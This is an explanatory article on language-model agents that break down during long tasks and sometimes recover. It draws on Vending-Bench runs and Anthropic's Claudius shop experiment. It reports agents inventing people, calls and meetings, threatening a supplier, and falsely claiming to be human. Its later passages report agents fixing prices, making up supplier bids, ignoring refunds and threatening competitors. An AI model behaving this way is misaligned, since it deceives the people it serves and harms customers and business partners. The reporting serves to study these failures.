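# Spontaneous recovery of language-model agents from breakdown

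## How a long-running agent works, breaks down and recovers

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, carries out a task through a series of actions. Some agents that work for days or weeks start behaving absurdly, sometimes for hundreds of messages. They declare a working business dead, claim to be human, or blame a nonexistent saboteur. Most of these runs never recover, but in a few the agent later returns to sensible work with the same model and unchanged weights (the numbers set in training that determine the model's output), occasionally without anyone repairing it.

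The weights do not change during a run, so the difference has to come from what the model reads or from chance in how it picks its words. What it reads depends on the software around it.

### The agent loop

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as a language model that uses tools by itself in a loop. A tool is any function the model can ask for, such as a web search or an email. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents work in much the same way:

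1. The software around the model puts together a text. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions about the agent's role and goal, and continues with the history of the run so far.
2. The model reads this text and produces the next message, which is either plain words or a tool call, a request in a set format.
3. If the message is a tool call, the software carries it out and adds both the call and the result to the history.
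4. The software sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle begins again.

Each message in the history counts as one turn, whoever or whatever produced it. The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes it as the system that controls when the model runs, what it reads and what it may do.

Codex stops and waits for its user once the model replies without calling a tool. An agent that has to run a business for months has no user waiting, so the scaffold needs another way to keep it going. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. Whenever a model didn't use a tool, the scaffold sent the same line: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." An agent in this set-up cannot end the run just by no longer using tools, and it may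 do nothing useful for a thousand turns and still get another prompt after each one.

Each call to the model is independent, so the text it receives must include any information it needs about the past, as Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg explain in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026). If an agent writes that its supplier has cheated it, the history supplied at the next turn includes that sentence alongside emails and tool results, so the agent's own earlier words become part of its evidence about the world.

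### What drops out of view and what stays

The context window is the text that the model can read when it produces its next turn. Every model has an upper limit, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and scaffolds often impose a lower one. In most Vending-Bench experiments, the agents received only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, although the models could take between 100,000 and 2 million. This is a sliding window, in which the oldest turns drop out as new ones are added.

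In a simple example, an agent's context window holds 1,000 tokens and each turn uses 200, so five turns fit. This count leaves out the system prompt because the scaffold sends it every time. At turn 3, the agent wrongly writes that a delivery never came.

| Turn the model is producing | Earlier turns it can read | Can it read turn 3? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1–3 | yes |
| 8 | 3–7 | yes |
| 9 | 4–8 | no |

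From turn 9 onwards, the agent can no longer read the original sentence. But if it writes at turn 7 that it has closed the shop because the delivery never came, it can still read the claim that the delivery never came until turn 12. If it repeats the claim at least every five turns, the claim always remains readable. An agent that restates its false belief in every message can stay broken long after it can no longer read the first mistake.

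A statement can also persist in the agent's notes, which it stores outside the context window and can read again later. The Vending-Bench agents had a scratchpad and two kinds of database for notes. If the agent in the example saves "delivery failed, shop closed" and opens its notes at turn 40, the tool result puts the claim back into the history at turn 41. By then, the delivery notice that refuted it may no longer be in the context. Notes also remain after a reset, when the agent starts again with an empty context. Anthropic describes a Claude agent playing Pokémon that read its notes after each reset and continued training sessions lasting hours. But notes have an effect only if the agent opens them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer in Vending-Bench, wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never retrieved them.

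Newer scaffolds often use subtler methods than dropping the oldest turns. One of these, compaction, replaces the history with a summary. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Claude, compares compaction with a lighter method that deletes old tool results but keeps the model's own words. Either method could preserve a false claim, because a summary may repeat it, and deleting tool results may remove the evidence but leave the agent's conclusion.

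### Breakdowns, mistakes and software faults

A breakdown is a lasting period when an agent that could do its task acts on false beliefs about its situation or itself, or stops acting usefully. Ordinary mistakes are much more common. Claudius, a Claude agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it sold metal cubes at a loss, but the shop kept running. Most agents in *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, eventually got past errors that the environment reported, though often after a lot of trial and error.

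The step from mistake to breakdown is easiest to see in Vending-Bench, where the initial mistake was usually slight. An agent assumed that its goods had arrived because the delivery date had come, but they weren't due until later that day. It tried to restock the machine and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In the runs that broke down, the agent took the error as a sign of something much bigger, and then dealt with that imagined problem instead of the real one.

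Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, offer a definition that a computer can apply. Their "meltdown" is a shift from coherent, if incorrect, work to incoherent behaviour such as looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. They look for it in the mix of tools an agent has used over its last five steps. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of calls that went to tool *i*, the entropy of the mix is

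*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*

*H* is 0 when all five calls go to the same tool and about 1.61 (with natural logarithms) when each goes to a different one. A meltdown begins at the first step where *H* exceeds a set threshold and has risen by more than a set amount over the previous five steps.

The measure is good at detecting an agent that switches erratically among its tools. It would probably miss one that repeats a single action or calls no tools at all, and some of the Vending-Bench breakdowns were of this kind. One agent announced its tool calls in plain words, without making them, for about 1,300 messages. The measure also doesn't mark the end of a meltdown, so it cannot identify a recovery. Khanal and colleagues do write that "a confused agent tends to stay confused", which fits the rarity of recoveries in Vending-Bench. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) gives the word "meltdown"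 another meaning, unsafe actions in response to harmless errors. These actions need not involve any lasting confusion.

A fault in the scaffold can look like a breakdown from the outside. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code, its programming agent, meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers fixed the bug on 10 April. Someone who saw only the conversations could have mistaken the improvement for a spontaneous recovery.

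Even engineers can have trouble telling such faults apart. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which a bug in the scaffold, lost network data and a dead container (the closed-off environment where the agent ran) all looked the same from outside. An investigator who finds a strange transcript therefore has to rule out a fault before treating the episode as a breakdown.

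### Spontaneous and assisted recovery

An agent has recovered when it resumes sensible work on its task and keeps at it for a while. One sensible message among many absurd ones hardly counts. If the same breakdown happens again after a recovery, the agent has relapsed.

Recovery is spontaneous if nobody repaired the agent or tried to persuade it out of the breakdown, and assisted if people or other agents deliberately intervened. Real cases fall at various points on a scale between the two. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent in Vending-Bench that started selling again while its scaffold kept sending the automatic reminder is near the spontaneous end. Claudius, which claimed for about a day to be a human in a blue blazer, is harder to place because employees contradicted it but nobody repaired it.

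Recovery with outside help has clearer examples. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius later acquired a second agent as its manager, and how the two sometimes spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually dealt with the manager's rambling by using more forceful prompts. Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench and also runs real vending machines with agents in charge, describes a lighter form of help in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Employees and friendly customers helped keep an agent on track by reminding it of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether its plans were feasible.

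To place a case on the scale, an investigator needs the full trace: every turn, the contents of the notes, and ideally a record of which turns the model could read at each point. Excerpts can mislead. For example, Andon Labs monitors its agents with other language models, which often cannot determine whether an agent's statements are true because they read only a few consecutive messages at a time. The company therefore also reviews the history afterwards in larger pieces.

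A supposed trigger also has to come before the first sensible turn, preferably shortly before. The third requirement is a record of outside contact, which should include changes to the prompt, tools and software as well as messages from people and other agents. Any help missing from this record makes a recovery look more spontaneous than it was.

### Four candidate triggers

Four kinds of event could plausibly set off a recovery.

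An agent's old turns may drop out of its context. If its own gloomy or deluded messages keep it producing more of the same, it may improve once they are gone. But correct facts drop out too, and Andon Labs names this as one reason its agents make false statements. The evidence on shorter windows is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell as agents took more steps, and fell more steeply when the context was limited. In a small Vending-Bench comparison, with five runs per setting, agents with longer windows did worse. Neither result is about recovery itself.

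New information from outside, such as an email, a date or a tool result, may contradict the agent's false belief. It can help only if the agent looks at it, and an agent convinced that its business has failed has little reason to check the stockroom.

A person or another agent may send a message that challenges the agent or reminds it of its task. But messages from other agents do not always help. Andon Labs found that its agents' language was often most grandiose when they wrote to each other.

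The agent may also rewrite its notes, replacing a false entry or adding an explanation that lets it go back to work. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model of that name, shows why this could matter. When false statements got into the goals and summary of an agent playing Pokémon, they could take a very long time to correct, and the agent meanwhile pursued impossible aims.

A single case seldom shows which of these triggers caused a recovery, because they tend to occur together. In the example of the five-turn window, suppose that an email arrives as turn 8, saying that the goods are in the storeroom, and that the agent resumes work at turn 9. Turn 3, with its false claim, dropped out of the window when the email arrived. Either change might have been enough, or the agent might have needed both. Once a window is full, each new turn pushes out old text, so this overlap occurs whenever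 a message arrives just before a recovery. A message from a colleague probably also contains information, which the agent may then write into its notes. In Claudius's case, the employees' objections, the agent's discovery of the date and a note about a meeting that never took place all fell within about a day, and Anthropic could not say how the agent had recovered.

The order of events can sometimes rule out a cause. A note that the agent wrote after its behaviour had improved, for example, cannot have started the improvement. Testing the remaining causes requires rerunning the agent many times from a saved point shortly before the recovery, removing the email in some runs and restoring the old turns in others, and comparing how often it recovers. Many runs are necessary because the model's output varies by chance even when its input is identical.

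## Vending-Bench: one run that restarted and several that never did

The recovery that came closest to being spontaneous happened in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs released in February 2025. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business dead, did nothing useful for hundreds of messages, and then went back to selling. Other agents in the same simulation broke down after a similar mistake and never recovered.

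### The simulation

Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, designed Vending-Bench to test whether a model can stay coherent over a long task whose individual steps are easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to keep its vending machine running. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices and collects the takings. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model got five runs, most of which used around 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours.

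Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies using web search results about the real companies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the price, weekday, month and weather. The agent cannot handle goods itself, so it sends written instructions to a sub-agent, which can fill the machine from the storeroom, collect cash, change prices and count the stock in the machine.

Simulated time passes when the agent uses a tool. Most tools advance the clock by between five minutes and five hours, and one skips to the next morning, when the agent learns what it sold and whether it has new email. An agent that only writes text therefore seems to stop the clock. No fees fall due, suppliers don't answer, and the agent receives only the automatic reminder to continue its mission. It also can't read further back than its 30,000-token window.

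Results varied enormously, even between runs of the same model. In the table, net worth means cash plus unsold goods at their wholesale price.

| | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| One human | $844 | – | 344 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
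| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 56% |

The human had five hours and no earlier knowledge of the task. Sonnet beat this one person on average, but each of the four models sold nothing in at least one run.

### The mistake behind most of the breakdowns

When an agent orders goods, the wholesaler emails back an expected delivery date. A second email arrives once the goods are in the storeroom. The agents that tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date hadn't waited for this second email and were hours too early.

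Such an agent didn't need outside help as long as it kept advancing the simulation's clock, because evidence against its false belief would soon arrive by email.

The daily fee makes every delay costly, but removing it did not increase sales in extra runs that Backlund and Petersson did with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Without the fee, the agent seemed to get stuck skipping from one day to the next instead of trying to sell anything. Raising the fee to $5 ended every run within 100 simulated days.

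### The Gemini 2.0 Flash run

The Gemini agent tried to restock before its goods had arrived, and treated the resulting error as a sign that it had failed. At message 245 it wrote that the business had failed and that it could not continue the mission. At message 970, still doing nothing useful, it begged for something to do and offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. Two messages later, it asked whether it was just a collection of algorithms in a digital prison.

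By message 1,002 the agent had started writing about itself in the third person, in brackets, as if telling a story. In the story, "the agent" hardly notices that an email has arrived and assumes it is another shipping notice about products it can't reach. But it is a little curious and has nothing to lose, so it checks its inbox with a sigh.

At message 1,081, the agent returned in its story to an email it said it had seen before. This time it noticed that the email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, so the goods could have arrived after that attempt failed. The agent asked the sub-agent to restock, the sub-agent did so, and the machine made some sales.

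The announcement of failure and the discovery of the date are 836 messages apart, about 42% of a full run. Backlund and Petersson don't say how many items the agent then sold or how long it kept trading, so the recovery may have been brief. They mention some other runs that derailed and later resumed sales, but they document only this one with messages.

No person intervened, and the reminder at message 971 had the same wording as the one at message 244. That leaves three of the four candidate triggers: the loss of old turns, new information and rewritten notes. Notes are not mentioned in any of the published messages.

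New information could explain the recovery, because the email contained the fact that the agent needed. But if the agent had already read the email, its arrival can't have been enough, and something must also have changed in how the agent read it. The only evidence for an earlier reading is a line in the agent's own story, and the published messages don't show when it first opened the email. It may have done so at message 1,002, in which case it would have taken another 79 messages to realize what the email meant.

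The agent also did something other than talk during its long breakdown. If it had answered every reminder in plain words, the reminders would have kept having even message numbers, as at message 244. By message 969 they had odd numbers, so at least one message of another kind must have come in between, perhaps a tool result. Occasional contact with the simulated world evidently didn't end the breakdown.

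### What the agent could still read

Whether the agent's early despair had dropped out of its context by the time it recovered is a matter of arithmetic. Backlund and Petersson don't do this calculation, and what follows is only a rough estimate. For message 245 to have left the window by message 1,081, the messages in between had to fill it:

30,000 tokens ÷ 836 messages ≈ 36 tokens per message

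The reminder is about ten tokens long. If half the messages were reminders, the agent's own messages had to average about 62 tokens, or 45 to 50 English words. Of the published ones, messages 245 and 970 are shorter than that, at 13 and 34 words, and message 1,002 is longer, at 66.

| Average length of the agent's replies | Total text after 836 messages | Could the agent still read message 245? |
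|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens (about as long as message 245) | 10,000 tokens | yes |
| 45 tokens (about as long as message 970) | 23,000 tokens | yes |
| 62 tokens | 30,000 tokens | borderline |
| 90 tokens (about as long as message 1,002) | 42,000 tokens | no |

Tool results could easily determine whether message 245 stayed in context. In the second row, twenty results of 350 tokens each would be enough to push it out. The few published messages are not enough to tell which row is closest to the truth.

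Only 111 messages separate the agent's begging at message 970 from its discovery of the date. To push the begging out of the context window, those messages would have had to average 270 tokens, several times the length of the agent's published replies. Unless it read many long emails in that stretch, the agent recovered with its pleas still in context, and had lost at most the oldest messages of the breakdown, including the failed restocking and the first announcement that the business was finished.

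Losing that layer might even have done harm. To see what the email's date meant, the agent had to know that it had tried to restock before that date. Either the attempt was still in the context window, or the agent had mentioned it again or tried again more recently. In its story, the agent calls the attempt "force_stock_machine()", which is not among the tools Backlund and Petersson name. It could be one of the sub-agent's commands or something the agent made up.

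All these figures depend on the message numbers in the paper, which contain at least one error. The same email from a Claude 3.5 Haiku run is message 1,460 in the main text and message 1,081 in the appendix.

### The switch to a story

The model switched to storytelling before it discovered the date, so the switch could have contributed to the recovery. A language model produces text that fits what came before. After many first-person messages saying that nothing more could be done, opening the inbox would have contradicted those messages. But a character in a story can despair and still be curious, and stories that take a character to its lowest point often go on to a change of fortune. "Reluctantly checks its inbox" fits the gloomy tone and also leads to a real action.

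Writing about the agent as a character may also have helped the model recover. An agent that has declared its business dead would have to contradict itself to say that the goods had arrived, but a narrator can improve the story by saying that the character overlooked something.

But the story may have been incidental to the recovery. A model that writes freely for hundreds of messages will probably mention its email at some point, whatever its style. Other agents also gave up plain first-person prose and did not recover. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote replies as police records and cosmic proclamations while its business stayed shut. Unlike the story, though, those replies were notices of closure and had no character who might go and look at something.

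Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with Backlund and Petersson, covers another breakdown in which a model turned to literary writing. Andon Labs had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in charge of a household robot and told it to return to its charger, which wasn't working. As the battery ran down, the model wrote therapy notes for itself and a musical about its docking problems. This is weak evidence against the story as a remedy, because the charger really was broken and the robot had nothing like the delivered goods to discover.

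A direct test would be to restart the Gemini agent many times from just before message 1,002, leaving the story unchanged in half of the copies and rewriting it in the first person in the rest, then count how many in each group opened the inbox and restocked. In a 2026 talk, Petersson described how Andon Labs copies a working agent and its history at a chosen moment and continues the copy in a simulation. The company used this method to replay one listener's request to a radio-station agent 25 times with each of several models. The same method would work for the Gemini run if its full history still exists.

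### Three runs that stayed broken

In the shortest of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs, the agent made the usual delivery mistake and also misread the rules. It thought the business would end after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and at message 193 it sent an urgent appeal to an executive team that did not exist. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business.

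The simulation has no way to close the business, so it kept charging the daily fee. The agent noticed the charges, but because it believed it had closed the business, it took them for theft. It complained of unauthorised fees at message 311 and wrote to the FBI's internet crime centre at message 359. At message 391 it answered the reminder by saying that the business was dead and that any further message would get the same reply. Twenty messages later it reported that $24 had been stolen, which is twelve days' fees, and that $476 was still "under attack". The $476 was enough to buy stock and keep trading.

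Its replies then moved further from the task. In message 430, it said that the laws of physics ruled out the business's existence, and message 471 was only a stage direction describing complete silence. The run's last message, number 1,076, is blank, and the reminder was still coming just before it.

OpenAI's o3-mini failed less dramatically. In its worst run, it also acted as if its goods had arrived, and it looked for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it stopped calling tools properly. At message 758 it wrote that it would now advance the simulation to the next day and named the right tool, but it wrote this as ordinary text instead of calling the tool, so nothing happened. After the reminder, it wrote almost the same sentence again, and this pattern continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

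The o3-mini agent stated the correct next step every time, but in the wrong format, and its recent history was full of examples of that format. Its context window probably still held correct examples too. One reminder and one of these short replies total about 27 tokens, so 1,300 messages would take up only about 18,000 tokens and leave room for older, working tool calls. If so, the agent kept copying its recent mistakes even though correct examples were available throughout.

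In these two runs, Sonnet and o3-mini received the reminder hundreds of times without effect, so the reminder alone cannot have been enough to bring about the Gemini recovery. The runs are weaker evidence about the sliding window, because an agent that writes very little adds little to its history, and old turns drop out slowly. The messages after Sonnet's message 471 would have had to average about 50 tokens to push it out of view before the run ended, but a reminder followed by a blank reply averages about five tokens per message. Unless many longer messages came in between, Sonnet could read its own declarations of silence until the end.

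Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, provides the better test of the window because it never stopped writing. It paid a supplier called Adrian Everett, checked its stock once before the goods came, and concluded that Everett had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed him every day, first threatening legal action in 30 days and then shortening the deadline until it reached one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50, made up of $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of fees and at least $30,500 for the destruction of its business.

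At message 1,319 the agent instructed its sub-agent to prepare a "nuclear" legal intervention, with a small-claims filing and a press campaign. At message 1,781 it repeated the instruction in even more extreme language, citing 124 days of grievances and damages of $54,520.50. An average of only 65 tokens across the 462 messages in between would have been enough to replace everything in the context window, and each of the two instructions is several times that long. By message 1,781 the agent almost certainly couldn't read what it had written at 1,319, and the false belief survived because the agent kept restating it.

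Haiku's breakdown also shows that an agent can see new information and still not recover. The agent used its tools constantly, so time passed and emails arrived. It must have read at least one of the supplier's replies, because it complained that his response was evasive. It added each day's $2 fee to the damages it claimed. The goods were in its storeroom, and it could have checked the stock at any time, but it kept threatening Everett until its money ran out.

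Some breakdowns were milder. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote at message 1,729 that it was down to its last few dollars, although it had about half of its starting money and a tool to check the balance. Another Sonnet agent, which had not understood how to stock its machine, attributed its poor sales to the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a business tax number and arranged meetings with vendors about other sites.

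Unlike the agents in these runs, the Gemini agent used the email to check its belief against a date, and accepted that the date proved it wrong. Haiku's context window had emptied and refilled many times, and new messages kept arriving, but it treated everything it read as further proof of the fraud. Old turns dropping out of the window may still have made the Gemini agent's change of mind more likely, but that cannot have been sufficient.

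### Whether it still happens in Vending-Bench 2

The models in these runs are long out of date, and Andon Labs has since replaced the simulation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the new version in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each run now covers a simulated year, and the score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, and customers demand refunds. Deliveries may come late or not at all, so missing deliveries, which set off many of the early breakdowns, should be more common than before. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* puts a run at between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

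Newer agents seem to cope with it. In the interview with Latent Space, the founders said models now survive the full year "all the time", whereas the early ones failed before the end. They also agreed with one of the hosts that later models have fewer breakdowns of this kind. Repeating the robot experiment with newer models produced only a faint version of the original crisis.

They think the old breakdowns happened because the context windows were very full and AI companies weren't yet training models for long contexts. Their paper gives this explanation little support, since they found no clear link between when the window filled and when sales stopped. The podcast host's explanation for the Sonnet run fits the messages better. The agent kept trying to quit and kept seeing the $2 charge, and each repetition threw it further off course.

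The improvement was gradual. In August 2025, Andon Labs reported on a Claude 4 Sonnet agent that acted as chief executive of a real vending business. Customers were asking for refunds, which the company's staff handled by hand, and for a while the staff didn't respond. After about half an hour, the agent was writing about a nuclear payment apocalypse and the annihilation of its empire, and it filled its records with notes and tasks that had no practical meaning. The breakdown closely resembled Haiku's, but it involved a later model and real customers.

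The reports from 2026 describe a different problem, misconduct that requires an agent to keep track of its situation rather well. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that fixed prices with its competitors and invented a rival quote to get a better deal from a supplier. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model set a Vending-Bench record while making up supplier bids and ignoring refunds. The founders also discussed with Latent Space part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the company's report on its tests of the model). That part describes aggressive business tactics, such as making a competitor dependent on the agent for supplies and then threatening to cut it off.

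Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, but apparently without a breakdown. Petersson linked the drop to Anthropic deciding to leave out some training in business skills. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* offers memory loss as another possible reason. The new scaffold compacts the history when it reaches the context limit. At the "Max" reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at "High", and the scaffold compacted its history more than twice as often. It did much better at "High", perhaps because it could remember things for longer.

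None of these sources describes a spontaneous recovery in Vending-Bench 2. Agents may seldom break down, but short breakdowns may also go unnoticed. The average of five final balances wouldn't reveal that one agent stopped working for three weeks and then resumed. The founders don't read every message either. Petersson told Latent Space that they used to ask Claude Code to look through the runs for anything interesting enough to post about. That kind of search is well suited to finding price cartels but likely to miss a few idle weeks.

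Even in o3-mini's most profitable run in the original simulation, Backlund and Petersson found periods in which the agent skipped from day to day without restocking or writing to suppliers. They saw similar swings in activity in most other models. Some of these idle periods may have been small breakdowns followed by small recoveries. *MerchantBench*, a newer test in which agents run a simulated online shop for a year, suggests that this quieter failure persists. Over 48 runs with eight models, the best set-up earned 27.3% of what human participants ended up with, and some agents gradually stopped acting or attended to less and less of the business.

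## The shopkeeping agent Claudius, 31 March to 1 April 2025

Claudius, the Claude agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, claimed for about a day to be human. It went back to normal work after telling staff that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke, which was not true. This second false belief seems to have helped it recover, whereas the Gemini agent in Vending-Bench recovered after noticing a fact that refuted its false belief.

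### A real shop, partly misdescribed

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the shop, under the name Project Vend, to see whether the results of Vending-Bench would carry over to the real world. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. The agent also had tools for keeping notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow.

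The part of the system prompt that Anthropic has published describes Claudius as "a digital agent" and states that the humans at Andon Labs can do physical work for an hourly fee. If the scaffold sent this prompt with every call, as scaffolds normally do, the model had a correct description of itself in its context throughout the episode. But the prompt also calls Claudius the owner of a vending machine and gives it a name, an email address and a "home office" at a street address, all of which would suit a human shopkeeper equally well.

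The agent was misinformed about its situation from the start. According to its instructions, it was communicating by email, but it was really using Slack. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the part of the wholesalers without revealing this to the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that Claudius discovered some of these deceptions. Claudius therefore had some reason to suspect that people were misleading it, although the suspicions it voiced were about other things.

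### From an invented colleague to a blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking. No such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent became hostile and threatened to find another restocking service.

*What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's article for *The New Yorker*, adds an exchange between Claudius and Backlund of Andon Labs. Claudius had emailed Andon Labs' management to complain about an employee's "unprofessional language and tone", and said it had also telephoned the main office. Backlund replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call, since the company had no main office. Claudius answered that it clearly remembered visiting the headquarters in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. In Anthropic's account, Claudius said it had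 gone there to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that runs such experiments, gave a slightly different version in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. He recalled that when an employee asked about an order, Claudius invited them down to the eighth floor and said they would recognise it by its clothes.

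Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry out a delivery. Claudius became alarmed about its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. At some point it realised the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, in which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

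Claudius did not run the shop well. Lewis-Kraus reports that an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes cut its net worth by 17% in one day in April. But overgenerous discounts were its usual kind of mistake, and Anthropic mentions no return of the human persona during the rest of the trial.

### Testing the triggers against the order of events

People corrected Claudius at least three times before it recovered, and it got worse after each correction. When an employee denied that Sarah existed, Claudius made threats. When Backlund denied the phone call, it invented an in-person visit, which was a stronger claim. The third correction prompted the emails to security.

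Correcting Claudius's ordinary mistakes often worked, at least for a while. One employee questioned offering a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Conceding the arguments about Sarah and the phone call was different because Claudius would have had to accept that events it had described never happened.

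The third correction may still have helped. The first two were about particular events, but this one was about what Claudius was, and it agreed with the system prompt. Claudius also reacted differently, treating the matter as a security problem instead of inventing more proof that it had a body. It may already have been taking the objection seriously, in which case the employees contributed to the recovery even though Claudius seemed to get worse at first. Their questions also mean the recovery was not fully spontaneous, although none of their messages seems to have ended the breakdown directly.

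The date is a better candidate for what ended the episode, because it came later in the sequence and was true. But it had been 1 April since midnight, and Claudius promised its deliveries that morning. The arrival of the day therefore did not end the episode, though becoming aware of it may have. The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that Claudius produced its explanation only "when April 1 was mentioned", which could mean that a person brought it up. In Anthropic's account, which is closer to the events, Claudius realised that it was 1 April. If someone did mention the date, people contributed more to the recovery than Anthropic's account suggests.

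The date, 1 April, made an April Fool's excuse plausible but gave Claudius no evidence that it was not human, whereas the date in the Gemini run was evidence against the agent's belief.

Claudius cannot have recovered by losing all record of the episode from its context. It told staff why it had believed it was a person, so it could still read about that belief in its recent messages or its notes. Losing some of the earlier turns, such as the argument about Sarah, might have made it easier to drop the persona, but this can't be checked without the trace. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the context window or said how the scaffold trimmed the history.

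The note appeared before Claudius returned to normal, so it could have caused the recovery. It could equally have resulted from a recovery already under way, because Claudius had to describe itself as something other than human to write that someone had made it believe it was human. The decisive change may have come a few messages earlier, and Claudius may then have put it into words in the note, which perhaps helped it last. Anthropic gives no clock times for 1 April and hasn't published the notes themselves, so outsiders cannot measure the time between the note and the return to normal.

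Anthropic reported that it was unclear why the episode occurred or how Claudius recovered. When CBS later asked how the agent had come to think it wore a blazer, Graham replied, "we just genuinely don't know".

### A false explanation and a real recovery

An agent that has gone back to sensible work counts as recovered even if it believes something false about its past, as long as that belief doesn't interfere with the work.

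Claudius's explanation met this condition because, although it was false about what had happened, it correctly implied that Claudius was not a person. It also accounted for the blazer and the promised deliveries, and it brought Claudius back to the description in its system prompt. Since the joke was over, Claudius had nothing more to do about it. The Vending-Bench agent that reported its daily fee to the FBI also had a coherent story, but in that story each new charge was another crime to report.

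The invented meeting in Claudius's notes also gave it a reply to its emails to security. A real reply was unlikely because its email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment. Without an ending like this, Claudius might have kept writing to security, as the Haiku agent in Vending-Bench kept writing to its supplier.

Claudius stopped making the false claim that disturbed its customers, but it did not get better at telling real events from invented ones. It had invented a conversation at the start of the episode, and at the end it invented a meeting, which happened to be convenient, in the same way.

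The invented meeting was now in Claudius's notes, where it could outlast the context window. If Claudius opened the entry weeks later, nothing would mark it as less reliable than a record of a bank balance. The entry might help by giving Claudius a reason to disregard its old claims to be human if it came across them. It might also do harm. According to the entry, people at Anthropic had tampered with Claudius's beliefs for fun, and an agent that accepts this could dismiss the next true correction as another prank. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone deleted the entry or whether Claudius ever read it again. Experiments on retained memory, covered later, give some idea of how much such an entry can matter.

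Claudius could have truthfully written that it had made up Sarah, the phone call and the visit, and that language models sometimes do this. That would also have implied that it was an AI and given it a reason to check its other memories. It is unknown why the model did not produce this explanation. The April Fool's joke may have been easier to produce on that date.

### An exit within a story

Anthropic's report says April Fool's Day seemed to provide Claudius with "a pathway out". The phrase hints that the model had written itself into a role and needed a plot development that would let it stop.

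*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that could support this. It proposes that a language model learns in its first phase of training to imitate many kinds of character, real and fictional, because predicting text requires it. Later training picks out and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. The model is roughly like an author, and the Assistant is like a character in a story it writes. Since many of the characters the model draws on are human, it sometimes writes the Assistant as if it were literally a person. The paper's examples include the blazer and a case where OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook and to have made mistakes while copying a number from the screen by hand.

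The theory explains Claudius's behavior as a fairly natural sequence. The prompt describes a business owner with a home office. The model adds a colleague, then a phone call, then a visit to sign a contract, and each addition makes a human narrator more likely in the next message. Employees then contradict the story by saying that the narrator can't be human. On 1 April, a prank is one of the most familiar ways to resolve that contradiction, and the character can be an AI again once the prank is over.

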